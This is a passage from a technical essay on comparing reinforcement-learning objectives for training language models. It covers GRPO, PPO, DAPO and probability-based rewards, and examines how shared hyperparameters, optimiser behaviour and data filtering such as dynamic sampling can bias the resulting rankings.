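| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

PPO and GRPO score almost the same. DAPO leads GRPO by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.7 on MATH, and the two tie on BBH. Lian reports no repeat runs or error bars.

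Even a real lead for DAPO could have several causes. Lian describes DAPO as averaging the loss over all tokens, loosening the upper clipping limit and dropping the KL penalty. In Lian's GRPO runs, KL coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 worked best, while 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, gave clearly worse accuracy. DAPO can't lose accuracy through a poorly chosen KL coefficient because it doesn't have one. PPO's standard loss also includes a bonus for varied output, and in a separate test that bonus lowered PPO's accuracy.

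Dynamic sampling, the part of DAPO that Lian switched off in the final comparison, added more than 25% to the time per step without improving accuracy. Lian suggests that it can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the model to learn from worse ones. But DAPO drops a prompt only when all its responses are right or all are wrong, and those responses have zero advantage anyway. The result may still hold, but it needs another explanation.

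Lian also found that GRPO's responses were shorter than DAPO's, whereas Liu and colleagues found that GRPO made responses longer. The two results are compatible because dividing by length favours both short right answers and long wrong ones. Which effect is more visible may depend on the task and the comparison method.

PPO is harder to match with GRPO because it trains a critic, which has its own learning rate, initialisation and loss. PPO also needs a setting $\lambda$ for how far to rely on the critic's predictions when computing advantages. GRPO has none of these. One way to hold hyperparameters fixed is to use the same values for every setting the arms have in common and standard values for the critic. This shows what happens when someone switches methods without tuning, but a badly trained critic could decide the result. Another way is to give each arm the same number of trial runs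 to choose its settings, which is fairer to PPO.

A narrower experiment can isolate the baseline. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting of later rewards, PPO's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. If both arms also share the loss, the averaging rule and the KL penalty, and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the only difference is whether the baseline comes from a critic or from the group. This would test the critic as a baseline, but not PPO as people usually run it, often with $\lambda$ below 1.

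It is also difficult to use the same group size for both algorithms, because PPO can learn from a single rollout per prompt, while GRPO needs more than one. Giving both 8 rollouts for each of 128 prompts prevents PPO from using its 1,024 rollouts on 1,024 different prompts. But if PPO is allowed to use 1,024 prompts, it goes through the dataset eight times as fast as GRPO.

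## Shared or separately tuned hyperparameters

Two arms can run the same code and still need different hyperparameter values. Researchers commonly give every arm the same learning rate, gradient-clipping threshold and KL coefficient, and call the comparison fair because no arm got special treatment, but the shared values may suit one arm much better than another. For example, an arm using VeriFree's probability reward and one using single-sample JEPO's log-probability reward can differ greatly even before training begins.

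### Four traces and two rewards

Suppose a group has four traces, and the reference answer has probability 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 given each trace respectively. Under the probability reward, the leave-one-out advantage of the best trace is $0.9-(0.5+0.1+0.01)/3\approx0.70$. The log-probability reward applies the same formula to the logarithms of these probabilities.

| Probability of the reference answer | Advantage, probability reward | Advantage, log-probability reward | Ratio |
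|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 2.43 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.37 | −0.50 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | −0.49 | −3.57 | 7.3 |

Treated as vectors, the two columns of advantages have lengths of 0.94 and 4.65, so the log-probability vector is about five times as long. The angle between the vectors is about 27 degrees, and the ratio between corresponding entries varies from 1.4 to 10.1, so no single multiplier turns one column into the other.

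Plain gradient descent multiplies each trace's gradient by its advantage, adds the results and scales the sum by the learning rate. If the four gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, the log-probability arm moves 4.9 times as far per step as the probability arm. At a shared learning rate of $10^{-6}$, its steps are roughly as long as the probability arm's would be at $5\times10^{-6}$. If the log-probability arm learns faster or collapses, the longer steps alone may be the reason.

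Adam removes this particular difference. With $m$ for its running average of the gradient and $v$ for that of the squared gradient, the update is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying every gradient by 4.9 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by 4.9, so the factor cancels in Adam's update. The difference in direction remains, because the advantages weight the traces before Adam acts on the summed gradient. Scaled to the same length, the advantages are 0.74, 0.17, −0.39 and −0.52 for the probability reward, and 0.52, 0.35, −0.11 and −0.77 for the log-probability reward. With the log-probability reward, a larger share of the step pushes the model away from the worst trace.

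Adam does not equalise the weights of different prompts either. If all four probabilities are a hundred times smaller on a harder question, the probability advantages shrink a hundredfold. The log-probability advantages stay the same, because dividing by 100 subtracts the same constant from every logarithm and the leave-one-out baseline cancels it. In a batch that contains both questions, the probability arm gives the easier one a hundred times the weight of the harder one, while the log-probability arm weights them equally, a difference that no learning rate can reproduce.

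Adam cancels the gradient's overall scale only while that scale is steady. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 for $m$ and 0.999 for $v$, a noise-free gradient that suddenly grows tenfold produces steps nearly five times the normal size ten updates later, because $v$ adjusts much more slowly than $m$. A log-probability reward is more prone to such jumps, since one trace that gives the reference answer a probability of one in a million can dominate its group. The constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, keeps Adam from scaling gradients much smaller than $\varepsilon$ up to normal-sized steps, so Adam would not make up for a probability reward of $10^{-56}$ on a proof.

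Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would also give the two vectors the same length without changing the angle between them. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that in large groups this division amounts to a positive rescaling, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. This is true only if the standard deviation is the same for all prompts, and in GRPO it usually differs from prompt to prompt.

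### Clipping, the KL penalty and momentum

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and the simplified gradients above, the probability arm's gradient stays at 0.94, while the log-probability arm's gradient shrinks from 4.65 to 1. The two arms then take almost equal steps even under plain gradient descent. But if clipping affects only the log-probability arm at nearly every update, that arm's steps are the same size whether a batch's signal is strong or weak, while the probability arm's steps still vary with the signal. A threshold of 10 would clip neither arm's gradient, and a threshold of 0.1 would clip both.

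A formula gives the effect of a shared KL coefficient $\beta$ when the reward $r(z)$ stays fixed during training. The best policy under the penalty is then

$$\pi^\star(z\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, training with the probability reward multiplies the likelihood of the best of the four traces relative to the worst by $e^{0.9-0.01}\approx2.4$, while training with the log-probability reward multiplies it by $0.9/0.01=90$. In practice $\beta$ is much smaller, often 0.001, and the penalty would not hold either arm back much by the end of a very long run. During training, though, the penalty is still weaker relative to the reward in the arm with the larger rewards. Adam cannot correct this because it rescales the reward and penalty gradients together.

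Momentum is the running average $m$ itself, and papers rarely tune its decay rate $\beta_1$ either. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) analyses how momentum in AdamW, the version of Adam most teams use, can keep moving the model after PPO-style clipping has set the current gradient to zero, when training reuses a batch for several updates. Two arms with the same clipping limit may therefore overshoot it by different amounts if one has built up more momentum.

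The default $\beta_1$ may also be too low. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising only $\beta_1$ on Qwen2.5-32B improved mean validation accuracy by nearly 2 points. Its theory, for a simplified one-prompt model, links the choice of $\beta_1$ to the learning rate $\eta$ through the ratio $\eta/(1-\beta_1)$. If $\beta_1$ stays fixed while the learning rate falls, the expected benefit of momentum shrinks faster than the sampling noise that hides it. Arms with differently noisy gradients could therefore work best with different values of $\beta_1$, although the experiments did not test that.

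Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can match or beat AdamW in this kind of training. Switching to SGD to save memory would bring back the full fivefold difference in step length.

### How a ranking can reverse

An arm with a longer advantage vector often works best at a lower learning rate. The next table uses hypothetical scores to show how this can affect a comparison.

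| Learning rate | Probability arm | Log-probability arm |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-7}$ | 50 | 55 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 54 | **59** |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 58 | 57 |
| $10^{-5}$ | **61** | 48 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 55 | 30 |

With a shared learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the log-probability reward beats the probability reward by 5 points, but at $10^{-5}$ it loses by 13. When each method uses its own best rate, shown in bold, the probability reward wins by 2. Readers of a table with only one learning rate therefore can't tell whether the ranking would change at another rate or with separate tuning.

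Something like this could have affected both the VeriFree comparison and the one by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Neither paper shows how its arms score at other learning rates, so readers can't tell how far each arm's learning rate was from the best one for that arm.

### Four protocols

Researchers can choose hyperparameters in four main ways. The compute estimates below assume four arms and, where there is tuning, eight trials. They exclude repeats with new seeds.

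| Protocol | Question it answers | Runs | Arm it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defaults | Which arm does better at the settings people already use? | 4 | The one most like the method the defaults came from |
| Tune one arm and copy its settings | What happens if someone who tuned for one method switches to another? | 11 | The tuned arm |
| Equal tuning budget for each arm | Which arm does better after eight trials? | 32 | Arms with few hyperparameters, or forgiving ones |
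| Report performance over a range | How does the gap depend on the setting? | 32 | Arms whose best settings lie well inside the range |

Using shared defaults saves the compute that separate tuning would need, and it shows how a new method performs with the settings a codebase supplies, which is how many people run it. But the usual settings for GRPO come from years of work on PPO and GRPO with 0/1 rewards, and were not chosen for a reward with a very different scale.

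When researchers tune one method and copy its settings to the other, the strength of the evidence depends on which method they tuned. On the invented curves, the log-probability arm would lead by 5 points if both arms used the learning rate tuned for it, and the probability arm would lead by 13 points if both used the rate tuned for that arm. A new method's win is strong evidence if it was run at settings tuned for the comparison method, because those settings put it at a disadvantage. The win is weak evidence if the settings were tuned for the new method and copied to the comparison method.

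Giving each arm the same tuning budget comes closest to comparing well-tuned arms, but the result depends on the size of the budget. Eight trials cover a learning rate well, but JEPO also has a coefficient on the answer term, a KL coefficient and a format penalty, and eight trials barely sample the combinations of all four. An arm with more hyperparameters may therefore lose even if it would perform better when fully tuned.

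Reporting the whole range is the most informative protocol because readers can then answer the other questions themselves. In the hypothetical example, someone who tried one of the five rates at random would average 55.6 with the probability arm and 49.8 with the log-probability arm. Keeping the better of two random tries would raise the averages to 58.2 and 56.5, and trying all five would give 61 and 59. A second try cuts the log-probability arm's average deficit from 5.8 to 1.7, which would matter to a reader who can try only a few rates.

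### TEMPO: PPO's settings for everyone

Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, tuned the hyperparameters for one arm and used them for the rest. Their method, TEMPO, joins the responses to a prompt into a tree that branches wherever they diverge. The value $V$ of a partial response is the average reward of the responses that begin with it. TEMPO adds the change in $V$ at each token to the usual GRPO advantage, so the extra credit or blame falls on the tokens where responses diverge.

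They swept PPO's hyperparameters on Qwen3-1.7B and chose the configuration that did best across MATH and MedQA, a set of medical questions. They then used that configuration as the starting point for GRPO, TEMPO and HEPO, a variant that trains on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. All four methods used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and the same mini-batch size, but only PPO had a small KL penalty. On MATH, PPO scored 81.6, HEPO 81.7, GRPO 82.4 and TEMPO 87.0.

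TEMPO's lead over PPO is the more convincing part of this result, since the settings were chosen for PPO. Its lead over GRPO is harder to interpret because neither method was tuned. Suppose half of a group's responses are right, and one token takes a response from a prefix with value 0.5 to one with value 1. Before the division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives that token an advantage of 0.5 and TEMPO gives it 1.0. TEMPO therefore gives some tokens twice the advantage at a learning rate chosen for PPO. The larger advantage may be why TEMPO works, but GRPO may also have done better with a higher learning rate, and a GRPO run at $2\times10^{-6}$ would have helped test this.

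Tran and colleagues did vary one hyperparameter, group size, for both TEMPO and GRPO. TEMPO stayed ahead with groups of 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the same model and dataset, but they describe the gains as only about 0.5 to 2 points, compared with 4.6 in the main result, which used groups of 6. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than its size. They also say they give the search space for each PPO hyperparameter, but the table lists only the final values, so readers cannot judge how thorough the sweep was.

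### OAPL: a search for one arm

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, proposed OAPL, a method for training on rollouts from an older copy of the model. It replaces the policy gradient with a regression. For each rollout, OAPL trains the log-ratio between the new model and the old one to match an estimated advantage:

$$\Big(\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o\mid x)}-\hat A\Big)^2.$$

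A second coefficient, $\beta_1$, sets how the method estimates the advantage. ($\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ here are not Adam's decay rates, which have the same names.) On competition mathematics, OAPL and GRPO both used AdamW with the same untuned settings, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a clipping threshold of $10^{-3}$. Ritter and colleagues then searched over two values of $\beta_1$ and two of $\beta_2$ for OAPL, and kept the pair with the best overall performance. They report no search for GRPO, which ran with the standard clipping ratio of 0.2.

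A new coefficient has no default, so someone has to pick a value, whereas GRPO's clipping ratio has been used in hundreds of earlier runs. That is a reason to tune OAPL more, but trying four settings for OAPL and one for GRPO gives OAPL an advantage even if the coefficients do nothing. If the four settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the best of the four will on average exceed the mean by about one standard deviation. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this advantage.

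The search over OAPL's $\beta_2$ was also partly a search over how often gradient clipping takes effect, which was never tuned for GRPO. At the first update after the two models synchronise, the log-ratio is about zero and the gradient of the loss is $-2\beta_2\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)$, so lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes this gradient ten times smaller. Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but clipping happens before Adam and its threshold is fixed, so smaller gradients are clipped less often.

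For code generation, Ritter and colleagues lacked the resources for a sweep, so they reused $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0.001$. OAPL still matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO. OAPL therefore seems to need little tuning, though DeepCoder came from a different pipeline.

### CAPO: two regimes

Conservative settings can hide a method's main benefit. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, proposed CAPO, which predicts how far each token's gradient would shift the model and drops the tokens with excessive shifts. At a learning rate low enough to be safe for GRPO, a method like this has little to prevent. They therefore compared two regimes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with five seeds each:

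| Regime | Learning rate | Responses per update | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1,152 | GRPO |
| Aggressive | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 96 | GRPO, Dr. GRPO, REINFORCE, CAPO |

In the aggressive regime, every method learned faster per response at first. The accuracy of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE then fell below that of the untrained model, while CAPO kept learning and never dropped more than about 8% of tokens. CAPO needed 30 times fewer responses than standard GRPO on MATH, and 9 times fewer on the average of eight benchmarks.

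The collapse is good evidence that CAPO tolerates settings that the others do not. The factor of 30 is weaker evidence, because the regimes differ in two hyperparameters and the comparison includes no settings between them. An aggressive update uses one-twelfth as many responses as a standard one. If GRPO had stayed stable with 96 responses at the lower learning rate and needed the same number of updates, the gap would have shrunk by a factor of 12. A fair comparison would run GRPO at the fastest settings at which it stays stable, which may not be those of either regime.

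Melo and colleagues tried to stabilize GRPO in the aggressive regime with tighter clipping and stronger KL penalties, but found that every setting that prevented the collapse also lowered accuracy. They tuned CAPO's two thresholds by hand, mostly over orders of magnitude.

Those thresholds are a good argument against shared settings. When Melo and colleagues added the same token filter to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE, the thresholds they chose varied across the three methods by a factor of 200 for predicted changes in the objective and by a factor of 100 for changes in the model's outputs. The objective threshold depends on how each method scales its advantages, so a value that suits GRPO could remove nearly all tokens or none with another method.

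### How much tuning is worth

In 2026, two teams measured how much one method's score changes when only its hyperparameters change. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, started from the recommended GRPO settings in the verl codebase. They searched over the learning rate and its schedule, the clipping ratio, the gradient-clipping threshold, the KL coefficient and the number of rollouts, allowing 48 hours for each search. The table shows average accuracy across GSM8K, MATH, OpenBookQA and MMLU.

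| Model | Recommended settings | Random search | BOHB | JF-HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 64.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | – | – | 82.9 |

BOHB is an established search method that stops poor trials early. JF-HPO, the team's own method, also runs most trials on a much smaller model from the same family. Every cell uses GRPO. Tuning it added 1.7 to 14.3 points, and on MATH it raised Llama from 23.0 to 48.6. By comparison, VeriFree and the learned verifier differed by at most 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gain from tuning may come from extra sampling, since the search allowed up to five rollouts per prompt and the recommended settings use three.

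In a test that varied one hyperparameter at a time on a small Qwen model, the learning rate mattered most and the KL coefficient least. The best learning rate also depended on its schedule. With a constant schedule, accuracy fell at rates above $10^{-6}$, but rates of $2\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ did better when decayed over the run. Sharing a schedule can therefore favour one objective even if each has its own learning rate.

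The effect of tuning also varies by task. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four scientific and musical tasks. They compared a practitioner's fixed recipe, tuned on other tasks, with eight-trial random and grid searches and with language-model agents that change the settings during training. On WildSci, a set of science questions, the recipe scored 53.2, slightly below the untrained model's 53.6. Random search reached 55.8 and the agents reached 58.5. With 500 test questions, the smaller of these gaps could be due to chance, but someone who ran only the recipe would have concluded that GRPO does not help on this task.

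On PaperSearchQA, a set of questions about biomedical papers, the recipe scored 39.0. Grid search also scored 39.0 and random search scored 37.6, so eight trials did not improve on the recipe. The agents reached 42.6, partly by changing the settings mid-run, which a search over fixed values cannot do.

### The search space can decide the winner

Separate tuning does not settle a comparison if the search leaves out hyperparameters that matter. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) showed this for optimisers, using image classifiers and small language models. An earlier study, which tuned only the learning rate, had found that Adam generalised worse than plain gradient descent. Choi and colleagues reproduced that result with the same tuning, but the difference vanished when they also tuned momentum and $\varepsilon$. In experiments based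 on another benchmark, Adam did worse than gradient descent with momentum at first, but did better once they tuned all the optimiser's hyperparameters.

The overlooked hyperparameter was often $\varepsilon$, which most papers leave at $10^{-8}$. Its best values spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. Choi and colleagues also argue that giving all methods the "same" search space isn't neutral, because it assumes that hyperparameters with the same name should take similar values. The thresholds in CAPO show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

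One method includes another if it can imitate it at some setting of its hyperparameters, and it then cannot do worse when both are fully tuned. "On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" applies this idea to optimisers, and in its experiments the more general optimiser never did worse beyond the error bars. LaTRO includes single-sample JEPO, since setting the coefficient on its log-ratio to zero gives JEPO's update exactly. LaTRO nevertheless averaged slightly less than JEPO in the VeriFree paper's mathematics experiment. Either the gap is chance or LaTRO's coefficient was too high, so the result doesn't show that JEPO is the better method. The same reasoning applies whenever a method loses to a version of itself with a penalty or bonus removed.

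A wider search space does not always make a comparison fairer. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the optimiser NadamW was the best of four when the search included $\beta_1$ and about level with AdamW when $\beta_1$ stayed at its default. Two older optimisers needed much wider ranges to cover all their good settings. Those ranges also contained many bad settings, so a fixed number of random trials was more likely to miss the good ones. A log-probability reward that works only in a narrow band of learning rates would have the same problem with eight trials per arm.

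### When nobody can afford to tune everything

Defenders of shared settings have two replies. Full tuning costs too much, and freedom to tune invites researchers to tune only their own method.

Separate tuning can take substantial compute, but the amount varies widely. Fang and colleagues report between 4,543 and 16,846 GPU-hours for their conventional searches on a 4B model, and tuning four objectives separately would take four times as much. Chen and colleagues searched for Qwen2.5-7B in 48 hours on two GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. On GSM8K, a full-size trial took 8.8 hours, so random search had time for about five trials. Using the small model cut the average trial time to 0.59 hours.

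Hyperparameters chosen on a small model may not suit a large one. Chen and colleagues ranked five configurations on models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and got a rank correlation of 0.90, which means the two rankings differed by one swap of neighbouring configurations. This is encouraging, but five configurations are very little data. Chen and colleagues also found that learning rates above $5\times10^{-6}$ could look good on the small model and cause overfitting on the large one. These experiments used only GRPO. If the best learning rate shifts with model size differently for two objectives, a search on the small model could favour the wrong objective.

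The worry about selective tuning is also justified, as the OAPL search shows. Shared settings rule out an open search for one arm, but readers still can't tell where the shared value came from. A team that spent months developing its method at $10^{-6}$ and then ran every other arm at $10^{-6}$ has tuned its own method, yet its table looks the same as one from a team that fixed the value in advance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that prior experience shaped their own search spaces and that the effort this represents is hard to measure.

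Running the same small search for every arm removes much of both problems. Researchers try three learning rates per arm, each about three times the last, and add another beyond the range if the best is at either end. They choose each arm's best rate on validation questions, rerun it with new seeds, and publish every trial. For four arms, the search takes 12 short runs plus any extensions. Most hyperparameters stay shared, but the search covers the learning rate, which mattered most in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and it would have revealed the reversal in the hypothetical table.

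If a team can run only one hyperparameter setting, the safest choice is the one that works best for the comparison method. If the new method wins, it does so despite a setting chosen to suit the other method, but a loss may only mean that it needed a different learning rate.

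## Using the same training data and starting model

Training every model on the same dataset rules out differences in subject, difficulty, quantity and label quality, which can matter as much as the choice of reward. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of questions, using the same rule-based verifier both times. Switching from mathematics problems to general questions raised the Minerva score from 50.6 to 54.9. Replacing the verifier with RLPR's reward, the average probability of the reference answer's tokens, added another 1.6 points. On TheoremQA, the new data added 1.9 points and the new reward 3.2. A team that changed both at once could have credited the reward with the full gains of 5.9 points on Minerva and 5.1 on TheoremQA.

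### The arms share prompts but not rollouts

A dataset for reinforcement learning supplies only the prompts and reference answers. The model generates the responses it trains on, and these change as the model is updated. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, where all the examples exist before training starts.

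At the first step, every arm has the same parameters and samples from the same distribution. After that, the arms' rollouts diverge. Suppose that after some training one arm solves a certain prompt half the time and another solves it 10% of the time. With groups of eight and 0/1 rewards, a group contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$k(p)=1-p^8-(1-p)^8,$$

which is 99% for the first arm and 57% for the second. The first arm therefore learns something from the prompt nearly every time it comes up, while the second learns nothing from it 43% of the time. A small early lead can grow in this way, including a lead that arose by chance.

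The comparison is still fair when the rollouts diverge, because anyone who trains with an objective also gets the rollouts it leads to. Their effect should count when judging which objective produces the better model. But the divergence makes differences between the arms harder to explain. If the VeriFree arm has less noisy gradients than the verifier arm at step 2,000, the cause could be the estimator, the different text that the two models are generating by then, or both.

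### A filter that keeps only short answers

Researchers rarely use a dataset unfiltered, and a filter can suit one objective better than another even when every arm trains on the same filtered data. Zhou and colleagues' filter, which kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, is a clear example.

VeriFree's reward is the probability of the whole reference answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has probability 0.9, a 5-token answer has probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$. A 200-token answer has probability $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. Training depends on the differences between rewards, which shrink in the same way. The table shows the gap in reward between a good trace, which gives every token of the reference answer a probability of 0.9, and a worse trace, which gives every token 0.8.

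| Length of reference answer | Probability (VeriFree) | Log-probability (JEPO) | Average token probability (RLPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 50 tokens | 0.005 | 5.9 | 0.10 |
| 200 tokens | $7\times10^{-10}$ | 23.6 | 0.10 |

In a batch with a 5-token and a 50-token answer, VeriFree gives the short answer about 51 times the weight of the long one. The log-probability reward gives the long answer ten times the weight of the short one, and RLPR's reward weights them equally. The seven-token limit on answers keeps VeriFree's reward varied enough to learn from, but it also excludes the long answers for which Tang and colleagues designed JEPO.

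Zhou and colleagues say they applied the limit to improve the data's quality and reliability and to reduce its size. Yu and colleagues see it as a way to stabilize the probability reward, and object that it makes the data less diverse. When they replaced RLPR's reward with the likelihood of the whole answer, on data without the limit, the TheoremQA score fell from 55.4 to 33.5 and the Minerva score from 56.5 to 34.2. Before training, the model had scored 41.4 and 37.6, so training with the likelihood reward made it worse on both.

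That result probably overstates the effect on VeriFree itself, which also has a separate training term for the reference answer. The cause is uncertain because Yu and colleagues define the likelihood with a length correction in one place but discuss it as a plain product in another. With the correction, the reward would no longer shrink geometrically with length, and the more likely problem would be its sensitivity to single unlikely tokens.

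With each of three prompt templates, RLPR also scored higher than VeriFree when both were used to train Qwen2.5-3B on VeriFree's filtered dataset. This is stronger evidence for RLPR than its lead in the main table, because the filter had been chosen for VeriFree.

### Good reasons to filter

Keeping only questions with short answers also makes a verifier-based arm possible. A rule can check "8/5", but no simple rule can check a page-long explanation, and a model that judges long answers makes mistakes. Web data contains wrong reference answers and questions that make no sense without a missing figure, and these harm training in every arm. Removing questions that the model already solves saves compute. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove prompts that were too easy, which left 77,000.

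Prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards can also harm training. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts into six groups by how much their rewards varied. The gradient from the rewards grew with this variation, while the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) stayed the same. Prompts with little variation therefore trained the model mainly to satisfy the KL and entropy terms, and its reasoning drifted towards templates that ignored the question. Filtering out these prompts improved results on planning, mathematics and web navigation. The argument is weaker for pipelines without a KL penalty, such as Zhou and colleagues'.

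A filter is easier to defend if someone who did not know which arms were in the experiment would have chosen it. Removing nonsensical questions passes this test. A limit of seven tokens is harder to defend when one arm's reward depends strongly on answer length. The limit's effect also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A ten-digit number is ten tokens if the tokeniser splits it into single digits and four if it groups digits in threes, so the same limit can select different questions for two model families.

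### Filters that act during training

Dynamic sampling, which DAPO introduced, drops every prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Because the filter depends on each arm's own rewards, two arms that use it can still train on different prompts. An arm that improves faster loses its easy prompts sooner, so hard ones make up more of each batch.

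The amount of usable data also varies with the model. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that about 34% of a 0.6B-parameter model's rollouts came from groups with both right and wrong answers, compared with 44% to 49% for two larger models. The smallest model lost most of its data to groups with no right answers, while the larger models lost a greater share to groups with no wrong answers. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that more than 35% of questions gave no training signal in their runs with 1.5B and 7B models.

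With a probability reward, dynamic sampling removes almost no prompts, because eight traces hardly ever give the reference answer exactly the same probability. Applying it to both VeriFree and a verifier arm would therefore, in effect, filter only the verifier arm. RLPR's filter suits continuous rewards better. It drops prompts whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, which follows a running average of the standard deviation. Without this filter, RLPR's score fell from 55.4 to 52.5 on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 55.1 on Minerva. These drops of 2.9 and 1.4 points are nearly as large as RLPR's leads of 3.2 and 1.6 points over the rule-based arm, so it matters whether that arm had a comparable filter.

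RLPR's rule can select different prompts for different rewards even when the traces are identical. The earlier example had four traces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The standard deviation of the probability reward is 0.35 for that prompt and 0.0035 for a harder prompt where all four probabilities are a hundred times smaller. If the threshold is half the average of these two standard deviations, the filter drops the harder prompt. Under a log-probability reward, the standard deviation is 1.74 for both prompts, so the filter keeps both. Filtering on the standard deviation of a probability reward therefore partly filters on answer length, since longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

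Some methods include their own rule for filtering prompts. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts where at least half the rollouts are wrong, and does significantly better with this rule than with ordinary dynamic sampling. If ReNCE used its own rule and GRPO used dynamic sampling, any difference in results could come from the objective, the filter or both. Running both methods with both rules would show how much the filter contributes.

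The evidence on whether dynamic sampling raises accuracy is mixed. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) notes that it contributed more to DAPO's lead over GRPO than any of DAPO's other changes. But in *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5B model trained with GRPO averaged 71.2 without dynamic sampling and 70.6 with it, and Lian found no gain either.

### Does dropping uniform groups bias the update?

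Two papers from 2026 argue that filtering out uniform groups, where every answer gets the same reward, distorts group-based advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average advantage in the remaining groups is lower on hard prompts (success rate below one half) and higher on easy ones than it would be if the true success rate were the baseline. *Learning from Hard Prompts* shows that on hard prompts, this filtering strengthens the penalty for wrong answers much more than the reward for right ones.

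The table works this out for a prompt with a success rate of 10%, groups of eight and Dr. GRPO's advantages.

| | All groups | Mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts that are right | 10% | 17.6% |
| Average advantage of a right answer | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Share × advantage, right answers | 0.079 | 0.138 |
| Share × advantage, wrong answers | −0.079 | −0.138 |

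The filter nearly doubles the penalty for each wrong answer, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* says. But mixed groups also contain more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the last two rows show that the total positive and total negative advantage both grow by a factor of 1.76. A right answer's advantage is below the 0.9 that the true success rate would give, as Yang and colleagues say, but it was just as low before the filter. It is lower because the group mean includes each answer's own reward, which makes advantages in Dr. GRPO 7/8 of those in RLOO.

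The factor of 1.76 is $1/k(0.1)$, and across prompts it cancels. A uniform group contributes nothing to the update, so if a prompt's average update over all groups is $g_x$, its average over mixed groups is $g_x/k(p_x)$. The prompt also enters the filtered batch in proportion to $k(p_x)$. With equally likely prompts, the average update of the filtered batch is

$$\frac{\sum_x k(p_x)\,\dfrac{g_x}{k(p_x)}}{\sum_x k(p_x)}=\frac{\sum_x g_x}{\sum_x k(p_x)}.$$

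The filter changes only the size, not the direction. Yang and colleagues state that their theorem concerns the groups that remain after filtering and does not show that the baseline is biased over all groups. They report that giving hard prompts more weight improved GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The extra weight may be a good idea, but the calculation suggests that it works by changing the objective rather than by correcting an error in the average update.

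The cancellation holds only if the program replaces each dropped prompt with a new one and uses each batch for one update. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes DAPO as drawing new prompts, whereas *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes dynamic sampling as generating more responses to the same prompt until there is at least one success and one failure. If the program keeps redrawing groups for the same prompt, every prompt enters the batch equally often and its weight is $1/k(p)$. This is a different objective, in which a prompt with a 1% success rate has about 13 times the weight of one with a 50% rate.

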